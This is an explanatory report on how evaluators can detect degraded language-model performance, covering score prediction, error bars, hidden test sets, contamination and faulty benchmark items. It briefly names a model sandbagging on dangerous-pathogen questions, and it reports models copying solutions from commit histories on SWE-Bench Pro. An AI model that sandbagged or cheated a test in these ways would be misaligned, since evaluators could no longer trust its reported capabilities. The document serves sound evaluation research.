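Neither BenchPress nor the Epoch formula works for a private test that no other model has taken. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could predict a score from only a written description of the test.

EvalCast is a collection of 2,290 scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o reported in research papers. Each score is paired with a description of the test and its setup that leaves out the test's name and all results. GPT-5 read each description and predicted the score on a scale of 0 to 100. Its average error was 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 points for results from 2025. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points, respectively. Seven doctoral students who tried 140 of the predictions missed by 19.6 points on average.

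GPT-5 could have seen some of the results during its training. To check this, the researchers also had it predict 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. The average error with web search was 14.1 points, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the success. For the 23 predictions in which GPT-5 was more than 50% confident, the error was 9.3 points. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the error is still about as large as the nine-point shortfall on the biology test.

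GPT-5 was better at predicting relative difficulty. Given two parts of the same dataset, it often predicted correctly which would produce the higher score, and it was more reliable when the true gap was large. An evaluator could use this to check whether a new set of tasks is likely to be harder than an old one, but not to decide whether a model's score has dropped by nine points.

Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest prediction errors on tests scored by accuracy. In about a third of them, GPT-5 predicted a score too close to the one expected from guessing. In another third, it underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps of reasoning. The study covered only two target models, and GPT-5's training data included information about both. Predictions for an unfamiliar model could well be worse, since a description of the test contains no information about the model.

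### From the demands of each item

A more exact approach rates every item separately. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, and how unusual the task is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample of items its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. The method, called ADeLe, later appeared in *Nature* (2026).

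To profile a system, an evaluator runs it on the rated items and plots its success rate against the level of each demand. The system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. Unlike a capability on the Epoch scale, this number doesn't depend on how other models perform.

The researchers trained a separate statistical classifier for each of 15 models. Each classifier uses an item's 18 ratings, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. The expected score on a test is the average of these probabilities. For example, a test with three items whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 has an expected score of 67%.

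Zhou and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the classifier separated successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the classifier's training, and 0.75 for benchmarks left out entirely. The drop on left-out benchmarks was largest for models built for step-by-step reasoning.

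An expected score depends more on whether the probabilities are right on average. The calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates, was 0.01 on familiar tasks, 0.02 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.04 on unfamiliar benchmarks. These figures are averages over models and large pools of items, so the error on one small test could be larger.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that predictions for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B were about 88% accurate on unfamiliar tasks. The 2025 paper reports AUROC, which is different from the share of correct predictions, and gives GPT-4o 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o answered 71% of all the items correctly, so always predicting success would have been right for 71% of them.

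Of these methods, ADeLe seems the best suited to a private test that no other model has taken. The evaluator needs the suspect model's results on the public items and ratings for the private ones. If the private items have to stay secret, a language model running on the evaluator's own machines should produce the ratings.

### If the system is already degraded

The table compares what each method needs and what happens to its prediction when something lowers the system's scores on every test. The errors come from different tests, and some are means while others are medians, so they allow only a rough comparison of accuracy.

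| Evidence | What the evaluator needs | Reported accuracy | Expected score after a loss on every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The compute figure, and smaller models with the same recipe to run on the test | Mean error of 2.0 points (Krajewski and colleagues) | Unchanged |
| Other scores | Several scores for the system, and other models' results on the test | Median error of 4.6 points (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) | Falls |
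| Capability scale | Scores on at least four benchmarks, and other models' results on the test | R² of 0.71 to 0.81 on well-covered benchmarks (Ho and colleagues) | Falls |
| Description of the test | A description, and a system that the predicting model already knows | Mean error of about 15 points (Park and colleagues) | Unchanged |
| Demands of each item | The system's results on rated items, and ratings for the new items | Calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04 on unfamiliar material (Zhou and colleagues) | Falls |

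In the biology example, a fault that lowered all the scores could go unnoticed. Suppose a faulty server had lowered both public scores by ten points, to 70% in coding and 50% in chemistry. The same calculation would then predict 56% for biology, and the observed 58% would look slightly better than expected, although the model should have scored much higher.

The shortfall may therefore be visible or hidden, depending on the age and origin of the public scores. If they date from the model's release and the fault began later, the expected score is still 67% and the shortfall is visible. If the evaluator measured them this week through the same faulty service, the fault lowers the expected score too, and the shortfall disappears. Scores from release may come from a different harness, so the evaluator should rerun one or two of those tests. If the new scores are also well below the published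 ones, a fault in the service or a difference in the harness is more likely than a weakness specific to biology.

A loss confined to one subject is easier to find than a general one. A model that sandbags only on questions about dangerous pathogens still gets its usual scores in coding and chemistry, so the biology score predicted from them stays high while the actual score drops. A fault that cuts off long documents is also easier to find if the evaluator bases the prediction on tests with short questions.

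A developer can also compare two predictions of the same score. If the training compute implies 70% on a biology test but the model's current scores on other tests imply only 56%, the model may be underperforming on tests in general. Poorly chosen training data could also cause the gap, so the developer would still have to examine the model.

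## How large must a shortfall be before it counts as evidence?

A shortfall is evidence of degradation if sound models rarely fall that far below their expected scores. The biology model scored 58% against an expected 67%. The less often sound models fall nine points short, the stronger the evidence that the biology model is degraded.

### Where the error comes from

Suppose the private biology test has 200 questions. Another 200 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score, because some sets happen to suit the model better than others. This is item-sampling error. The same questions can also give a different score on a second run, because language models choose their words partly at random. There is also prediction error, because the 67% is an estimate and a sound model's true level may be several points above or below it.

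The standard error of a score is the typical size of its random deviation. If the model answers each question once, and each answer is simply right or wrong, one formula covers both item sampling and run-to-run randomness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a sound model expected to score 67% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 200) = 0.033, or 3.3 points. The formula already includes run-to-run randomness, so the evaluator should not add a separate amount for it.

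The prediction error has to be estimated from past predictions. BenchPress, which predicts a score from a model's other scores, had a median absolute error of 4.6 points. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, half of them lie within 0.674 standard deviations of zero, so the standard deviation is 4.6 / 0.674 = 6.8 points.

The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard error is √(3.3² + 6.8²) = 7.6 points, most of which comes from the prediction.

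### The standardised residual

Dividing the residual by the total standard error gives the standardised residual:

z = (observed − expected) / total standard error

For the biology model, z = (58 − 67) / 7.6 = −1.2. If scores follow a normal curve, about 12% of sound models would score at least this far below expectation. This percentage is the p-value, and 12% is high enough that the shortfall is only weak evidence of a fault.

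A prediction interval puts the same idea in terms of a range of scores. The 90% interval runs 1.645 standard errors either side of the expected score, from 54.5% to 79.5%, and should contain the scores of nine out of ten sound models. The observed 58% lies inside it. An evaluator who forgot the prediction error would have used a standard error of 3.3 points instead of 7.6, which would have put the lower end of the interval at 61.5% and made the same score look like a clear shortfall.

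The evaluator needs a threshold for z below which a score raises an alarm. Only low scores matter here, so the threshold is one-sided, and setting it at z = −1.645 gives a false-positive rate of 5%. On this test, any score below 54.5% would raise an alarm.

The check is more likely to detect a larger loss. If a fault lowered the model's score by nine points, z would average −1.2 and fall below the threshold only about a third of the time, so the check would miss most such faults.

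### The smallest loss the check can find

For 80% power, the average score of the degraded systems must lie another 0.84 standard errors below the threshold. The smallest loss the check can reliably find is therefore:

smallest detectable loss = (1.645 + 0.84) × total standard error

With prediction error alone, this comes to 17 points. The 200-question test raises it to 19, and the figure is the same for an expected score of 70%. Adding questions soon stops helping:

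| Questions | Item and run error | Total standard error | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 points | 9.5 points | 24 points |
| 200 | 3.3 points | 7.6 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 7.0 points | 17 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 6.8 points | 17 points |

This method can barely detect a 3-point loss. Even with unlimited questions, it would raise an alarm only 11% of the time for a system with that loss, compared with 5% for a sound system. To detect the loss with 80% power, the evaluator would need predictions with a median error of about 0.8 points.

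More accurate predictions make smaller losses detectable. The training-compute curve of Krajewski and colleagues had a mean error of 2.0 points, which would lower the smallest detectable loss to about 6 points before accounting for sampling error. With a mean error of about 15 points, a prediction from a written description of the test could reveal only losses of more than 45 points.

A direct, paired comparison with a reference copy doesn't have this limit, so it can detect much smaller losses than a prediction can. Miller calculates, with assumed but plausible figures, that about 1,000 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models that answer the same questions.

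The 19-point figure is approximate. It is slightly too high because the public scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used to measure their errors already contain sampling noise, so adding the full 3.3 points counts some of that noise twice. But the error could be larger on a private test that few models have taken. The calculation also assumes that the fault has not lowered the scores used to make the prediction.

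### Related questions and repeated runs

The standard-error formula treats every question as independent, but tests often contain several questions about one passage or several versions of one problem. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. For such tests, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how similar the results are within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, while the ordinary formula gave 0.44.

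The effect can be just as large on a small test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were 10 variants from each of 10 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so in the second they contained the true score in only 51% of draws.

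A standard correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions from each source and ρ measures how alike the results are within a source, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 200 biology questions came from 20 research papers, ten from each, and ρ was 0.3. The multiplier would be 1.9, which would raise the sampling error from 3.3 to 6.4 points and the smallest detectable loss from 19 to 23 points.

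An evaluator can't estimate ρ well from one model's results on a handful of sources, but can estimate it from other models' results, so the missing history matters less here. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the results of ten earlier systems to predict how much the score's spread would change if 40 tasks came from fewer software projects. The prediction was within 3% of the typical result for 119 other systems, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects, though individual systems varied more.

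Repeating the test reduces only the run-to-run part of the error. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. Repeats can never remove more than two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. If the same proportions held for the biology test, unlimited repeats would lower the smallest detectable loss only from 19 points to about 18.

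Repeated runs matter more when an evaluator compares two agents directly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points between runs. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, estimated that detecting one model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113.

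Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's word choice, is not a good substitute. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) note in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* that some models' outputs still vary at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. NAAIMES attributes part of this variation to how providers batch requests. A lower temperature can also change the model's average score, in which case the evaluator is no longer measuring the system people use.

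NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report error bars, run several trials per question and use a power calculation to choose the number of questions. Miller's formulas for error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many results are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such error bars are usually much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommend Bayesian and other alternatives. The choice of method makes little difference for the biology test, because most of the error comes from the prediction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes a more elaborate approach that uses a single statistical model to estimate question difficulty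 and separate the sources of variation.

### Intervals that do not assume a normal curve

A median error says little about how common large errors are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their errors as heavy-tailed, meaning that very large misses occur more often than a normal curve would imply. Their prediction intervals are wider than the normal curve would make them, especially at high coverage:

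| Share of scores the interval should contain | Width if errors were normal | Width of BenchPress's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17.5 points | 19.6 points |
| 90% | 22.4 points | 27.0 points |
| 95% | 26.7 points | 35.4 points |

BenchPress calculates these intervals by conformal prediction, which uses the sizes of actual past errors instead of an assumed error distribution. Suppose an evaluator has given the biology test to 19 sound models, predicted each one's score from the other models' results, and calculated the residuals. If a twentieth model is also sound and comparable to the others, its residual is equally likely to rank anywhere among the twenty, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the lowest. An evaluator who raises an alarm only when the new model has the lowest residual therefore has a false-positive rate of 5%, whatever the shape of the error distribution. With fewer than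 19 sound models for comparison, this method can't achieve a rate as low as 5%.

BenchPress gives less reliable predictions wider intervals. A small neural network estimates a risk for each prediction, which is high when other prediction methods disagree about the score or when the table contains few related scores. BenchPress then takes predictions whose true scores are known, leaving out the group being tested, and divides each error by its risk. It finds the value that 90% of these ratios do not exceed and multiplies it by the risk of the new prediction. If that value is 2, a prediction with a risk of 5 gets an interval of ±10 points, and one with a risk of 9 gets ±18.

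With this adjustment, an evaluator can tell which residuals are most informative. Among the fifth of predictions with the lowest risk, the median error was only 1.83 points. With errors this small, a 200-question test could reveal a loss of about 11 points. Predictions for a private test are unlikely to fall in this lowest-risk group at first, because few models have taken the test, but the evaluator can improve them by testing more models. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos increased the number of models with known scores on a benchmark from 5 to 20, the median width of their 80% intervals fell from 32.3 to 23.0 points, and the intervals still contained close to 80% of the true scores.

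Conformal intervals are reliable only if the model being tested resembles the models used for calibration. A model trained mostly on computer code may have no fault and still miss its expected biology score by more than the general-purpose models in the calibration group did. The stated coverage is also an average, so intervals that cover 90% of models overall may cover a much smaller share of specialised ones.

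### Many checks, and few real faults

An evaluator who checks a model on many tests will probably get a false alarm. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that a sound model fails at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The 3% drop in Claude Code, on one evaluation among many, raised the same problem.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of checks. Each of the 20 checks then needs a p-value of 0.25% or lower, and the smallest loss detectable on the biology test rises from 19 to 28 points. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the lowest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of all alarms, which may suit an evaluator who will follow up each alarm. The library *evalci* (2026)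 applies either method to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

If one fault may have lowered all the scores, the evaluator can also average the 20 residuals. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 7.6 / √20 = 1.7 points, and the evaluator could detect a loss of about 4 points. The errors for one model are likely to be correlated, however, so averaging will reduce the standard error by less than this.

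Even a single check can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 systems are degraded, and the check has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It will flag 16 of the degraded systems and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so about a quarter of its alarms will be correct. If the losses are only nine points, the power on the biology test falls to about a third, and about one alarm in eight will be correct.

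Other evidence can change this calculation a lot. If specific user complaints had already raised the probability of a fault to 20%, 80% of the alarms from the same check with 80% power would be correct. A second check can also help, but only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Another 200 biology questions with the same expected score of 67% would not meet this condition, because if that prediction was too high for the first set, it would also be too high for the second.

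### Setting the threshold before the test

These error rates hold only if the evaluator chooses the threshold without knowing the result. Someone who sees z = −1.2 and then decides that anything below −1 is suspicious has accepted a false-positive rate of 16%, not 5%.

The choice of prediction can matter as much as the choice of threshold. For the biology test, the predicted score was 71% using general ability alone and 67% using the two-factor method. With 71% as the expected score and a similar standard error, z becomes −1.7 and crosses the 5% threshold. An evaluator who tried both methods and reported only the first would have presented an unremarkable score as evidence of degraded performance.

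Evaluators can also cherry-pick from repeated runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting the best run after seeing the results, and an evaluator looking for degradation could just as easily select the worst. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the lowest of five scores will be about 1.7 points below the average even if the agent has not degraded.

NAAIMES considers preregistration best practice. Evaluators write down, review and approve their experiments and a draft report of the results before they get access to the model. For a check on the biology model, the plan should specify the expected score and its standard error, the questions and harness, the number of runs, and the alarm threshold. It should also specify how the evaluator will count refusals and crashed runs, since counting or excluding a dozen of them on a 200-question test could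 move the score by several points.

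## What do hidden tasks show that public tests do not?

Contamination can inflate a model's score on public tasks, but not on hidden tasks that have stayed secret. If the hidden tasks also match a public set in kind and difficulty, an evaluator can give a model both sets in the same week and subtract one score from the other, without needing any earlier result. The gap is harder to interpret than to calculate, because a sound model can score lower on hidden tasks for several reasons.

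### Building a hidden test

Hidden tasks are usually written to the specification of an existing public test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made a new version of GSM8k, the public set of mathematical word problems. Writers at the data company Scale AI saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a final audit. Because models make more mistakes with large numbers, the researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k. The remaining 1,205 problems became GSM1k.

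Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways whether GSM1k was as hard as GSM8k. People who saw four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets, though this is weak evidence because models that old solve very few such problems. The timed comparison involved only 14 people and measured speed as well as accuracy, so it could have missed a small difference.

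An evaluator also has to keep the tasks secret while testing. With a commercial model, the tasks must pass through the provider's servers. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests reasoning with puzzles on coloured grids, calls the tasks it uses to test such models semi-private, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges a small risk that they will leak. For the fully private tasks, developers give the foundation their software instead. In the foundation's second test, ARC-AGI-2, this software runs without internet access on four graphics processors for at most 12 hours, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026).

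New tasks may also duplicate public ones by accident. *Continual-ARC* (2026) started with 98 candidate rules for a private set of grid puzzles. It ran each candidate's solution program on all 1,920 public ARC tasks and dropped six candidates because their programs also solved public tasks. The final set has 50 rules.

Limiting the number of runs matters because developers can use repeated runs to tune a system to a test they never see. Suppose a developer submits twenty equally able versions of a model, whose scores on the hidden test differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer keeps the version with the best score, that score will be, on average, nearly 4 points above the version's true level.

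Hidden tasks eventually leak or become too easy. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. They also kept a few finished problems out of the set in case the rest leaked through a provider.

### ImageNetV2 and the problem of equal difficulty

Much of this work follows an example from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and by 2019 researchers had been tuning systems on its public test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to build the original test to find out whether the scores were still genuine. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, had crowdworkers confirm what each one showed, and chose ten per category. They published the resulting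 10,000 images as ImageNetV2, but the systems that already existed had not been tuned on them.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best system's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance could explain a fall of only about one point.

The newest systems lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking barely changed. If tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest systems should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder. To see how much the selection of images mattered, the researchers built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool of photographs, using different rules about how many crowdworkers had to agree on the label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points.

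The 11.8-point drop occurred on the set meant to match the original in difficulty. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of this drop to the matching process. Recht and colleagues had estimated how clear each photograph was from the votes of about ten crowdworkers. A photograph that convinces half of all people will sometimes convince eight out of ten. The new pool contained more unclear photographs than ImageNet did, so more of its apparently clear images had received high votes by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new people about each image, they chose the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Engstrom and colleagues estimated the drop at 11.7 points, of which 3.6 ± 1.5 points remained unexplained after they corrected for this bias.

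The same thing can happen with written questions. If an evaluator drafts mostly hard questions and keeps those that seven out of ten testers answered correctly, the selected set will be harder than the testers' results imply. Giving them to a new group of testers would reveal the difference.

### GSM1k and signs of memorisation

Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell much more for some models than for others on GSM1k, which had not happened on ImageNet. The worst model scored about 8 points lower than on GSM8k. Almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

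If the models had memorised GSM8k, they should assign its text unusually high probability. The researchers measured this and found that models assigning higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose. Llemma, a mathematics model whose training data is public and contains a few GSM8k problems, had almost no gap. A version of Mistral trained to reason step by step had one of the largest gaps, although it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar material, or chosen the version that scored best on GSM8k.

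A model with a large gap could still do more than recite answers. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

### Measuring one model against the others

The average gap across many models depends mainly on the two tests. An evaluator who wants to know about one model can compare its gap with the others'. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, gave a formula for this comparison and called the result effective robustness:

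effective robustness = hidden score − β(public score)

Here β(public score) is the expected hidden score, meaning the one that ordinary models with the same public score usually get, so effective robustness is a residual. Taori and colleagues were looking for systems with positive values, which hold up unusually well on new images, whereas an evaluator checking for degradation would look for negative values.

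To find β, the evaluator runs many models on both tests, applies the logit transform to the scores, fits a straight line, and converts the line back to percentages. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers but fitted the line only to the 78 that had standard training, so that unusual systems would not skew it. On ImageNetV2 the line fitted almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). On one set of video frames, where the categories matched less closely, r² was 0.83, and a system would have to lie further from the line to stand out.

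A simple model by Recht and colleagues explains why the scores might form a line at all. Suppose each system has a single skill, each item has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

score = Φ((skill − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, has nearly the same shape as the logit. Writing this equation once for each test and eliminating the skill gives:

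Φ⁻¹(hidden score) = u × Φ⁻¹(public score) + v

u = √(σ²public + 1) / √(σ²hidden + 1)

v = (μpublic − μhidden) / √(σ²hidden + 1)

The values of u and v depend only on the tests, so they are the same for every system. Harder hidden items make v negative and lower the whole line, but they cannot move an individual system off it. In practice, a model has more than one skill, so a specialist may fall below the line only because the hidden tasks contain less of its speciality.

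Suppose four ordinary models each fall by 10 points and a fifth falls by 18. The scores are close enough together to use percentages instead of logits.

| Model | Public score | Hidden score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| B | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| C | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| D | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Suspect model | 80% | 62% | 18 points |

The line is hidden score = public score − 10. A model that scores 80% on the public test should therefore score 70% on the hidden one. The suspect scored 62%, so its effective robustness is 62 − 70 = −8 points. The line predicts the other 10 points of its 18-point drop for any model. Whether an 8-point shortfall is unusual depends on how far sound models scatter around the line, and four models are too few to show that.

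The comparison, like a prediction from other scores, misses a fault that lowers both results equally, unless the public score was measured before the fault. If a faulty server took 10 points off both of model C's scores, C would get 75% and 65%, the same as the healthy model B.

### What a gap can mean

Contamination may have raised the suspect model's public score from 72% to 80%, which would explain the extra eight points. A model that scores 72% on the public test without contamination should score 62% on the hidden test, as the suspect did. In this case, the hidden score is accurate and the model has not degraded.

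Contamination is hard to prevent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company removed training documents that contained exact test questions with their answers, or that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test. It also removed documents with canary strings, which test makers add to mark material that developers should exclude. Reworded problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, still got into the training data. In one published example, the model had to add 27,903 and 32,768, which makes 60,671. It instead wrote 237, the correct answer to the original problem, although its working did not lead to that number.

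Memorised answers can therefore hide a decline. If a fault damaged a model's reasoning but not its memory, its score might hardly change on familiar problems but would fall on new ones.

An evaluator can check for contamination directly by trying to get a model to recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes such an attempt on a public benchmark of 500 real software repairs. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI published only a few strong examples and didn't report how often each model did this, so the results can't be used to correct individual scores.

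A gap may also appear because the hidden items are harder. That explains a drop shared by all models, as with ImageNetV2. It explains the suspect model's additional eight-point drop only if the hidden items are harder for that model in particular, for instance because they contain long documents, which it handles badly.

The ability may also not carry over to the new tasks. A model may have learned to repair popular open-source programs but not a company's private code. Its public score is not inflated, and the hidden tasks may be no harder for a person, but its skill was always narrower than the public test suggested. None of these three explanations involves a loss of ability. To show a loss, the evaluator would need other evidence, such as a better result from the parent model on the same hidden tasks.

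### Newer suites with private parts

Coding benchmarks now often include private sections. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) divided the 1,865 software tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* into 731 public ones, 858 held-out ones from other open-source projects, and 276 from the private code of startups. They chose open-source projects whose licences they expected to discourage commercial developers from training on the code.

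GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startups' tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. These drops of 26 and 34 points are hard to interpret because nobody had matched the two sets in difficulty, and Deng and colleagues attributed the gap to the difficulty of business code. The difference between the models is more informative, since Sonnet 4 scored almost 7 points lower than GPT-5 on the startups' tasks despite a nearly equal public score. That could reflect greater familiarity with the public projects or weaker skills in the startups' kind of software, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. The 858 held-out tasks resemble the public ones and would give a cleaner comparison, but the researchers kept them for future checks and published no scores.

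The environment can also leak the answers to a task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) evaluated agents in an environment modified to keep them from finding the answers. Models can cheat this way even if their training data isn't contaminated, and doing so could inflate a hidden score as easily as a public one.

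ARC Prize's tests are closer to the matched design. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public evaluation tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each task, and the foundation reports top scores only on the hidden sets. The case of Opus 4.5 shows why this rule is useful. Anthropic first published the model's score on the public test of ARC-AGI-1, the earlier version, then disclosed that it had trained the model on those tasks and replaced the figure with a semi-private score.

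Even when the public and hidden sets are matched, keeping tasks secret can change the system being tested. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a score of 72.9% on the semi-private tasks for a solver built on commercial models. To protect the tasks, the official run had to use services that kept no data, which Land found lowered the solver's accuracy. Part of any gap between the solver's public and semi-private scores would therefore come from using different harnesses.

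Some hidden sets are unsuitable for measuring the gap between public and hidden scores. ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made its public games unrepresentative of the private ones, which demand more adaptation, so every system should be expected to do worse on the private games. A hidden set can also be too hard to separate models. When ARC-AGI-2 was new, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3.0% on the new semi-private set. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that scores below 5% are generally not meaningful, so a model with half of o3's ability would have been hard to distinguish from it.

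New tasks can replace secret ones. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench use software agents to collect new coding tasks automatically (*Live-SWE-agent*, 2025). Epoch AI tests models on mathematical problems that nobody had solved when the models were trained, so the training data could not contain the solutions. But these problems have no public counterpart of equal difficulty, so the evaluator can't calculate a gap in scores.

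### Faulty items and false shortfalls

A test can also mark correct answers as wrong. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 27 of the 200 questions on the private biology test. A model that would otherwise score 67% can get credit only on the remaining 173 questions, so it would score 0.67 × 173 / 200 = 58%. The errors in the key alone would produce the nine-point shortfall.

Such an error rate, 13.5%, is not far-fetched. Reviews in 2026 found more in three prominent benchmarks:

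| Test | Items | What the reviewers examined | Faulty items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole set |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 731 | 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged | 200 to 249 tasks, or 27.4% to 34.1% of the public part |
| FrontierMath | 350 | All tiers, with AI assistance and then human review | 147 problems, or 42% |

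At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 59.4% of the reviewed tasks turned out to be flawed. In 35.5%, the automatic tests demanded details that the task never specified, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The 59.4% can't be extended to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 often failed for the review.

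Contamination makes this problem worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone, and in one case its reasoning referred to a detail from the software's later release notes. A model that codes equally well but has not memorized the fixes could score up to 6 points lower (31 of 500 tasks) and appear degraded.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, includes a separate reviewer's claim that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Unsolvable tasks are a narrower category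 than OpenAI's broken tasks, some of which have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes.

Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. The best pass rate on the public part had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the best score came from broken tasks. An audit of failures alone, like the one of SWE-bench Verified, can't find these passes.

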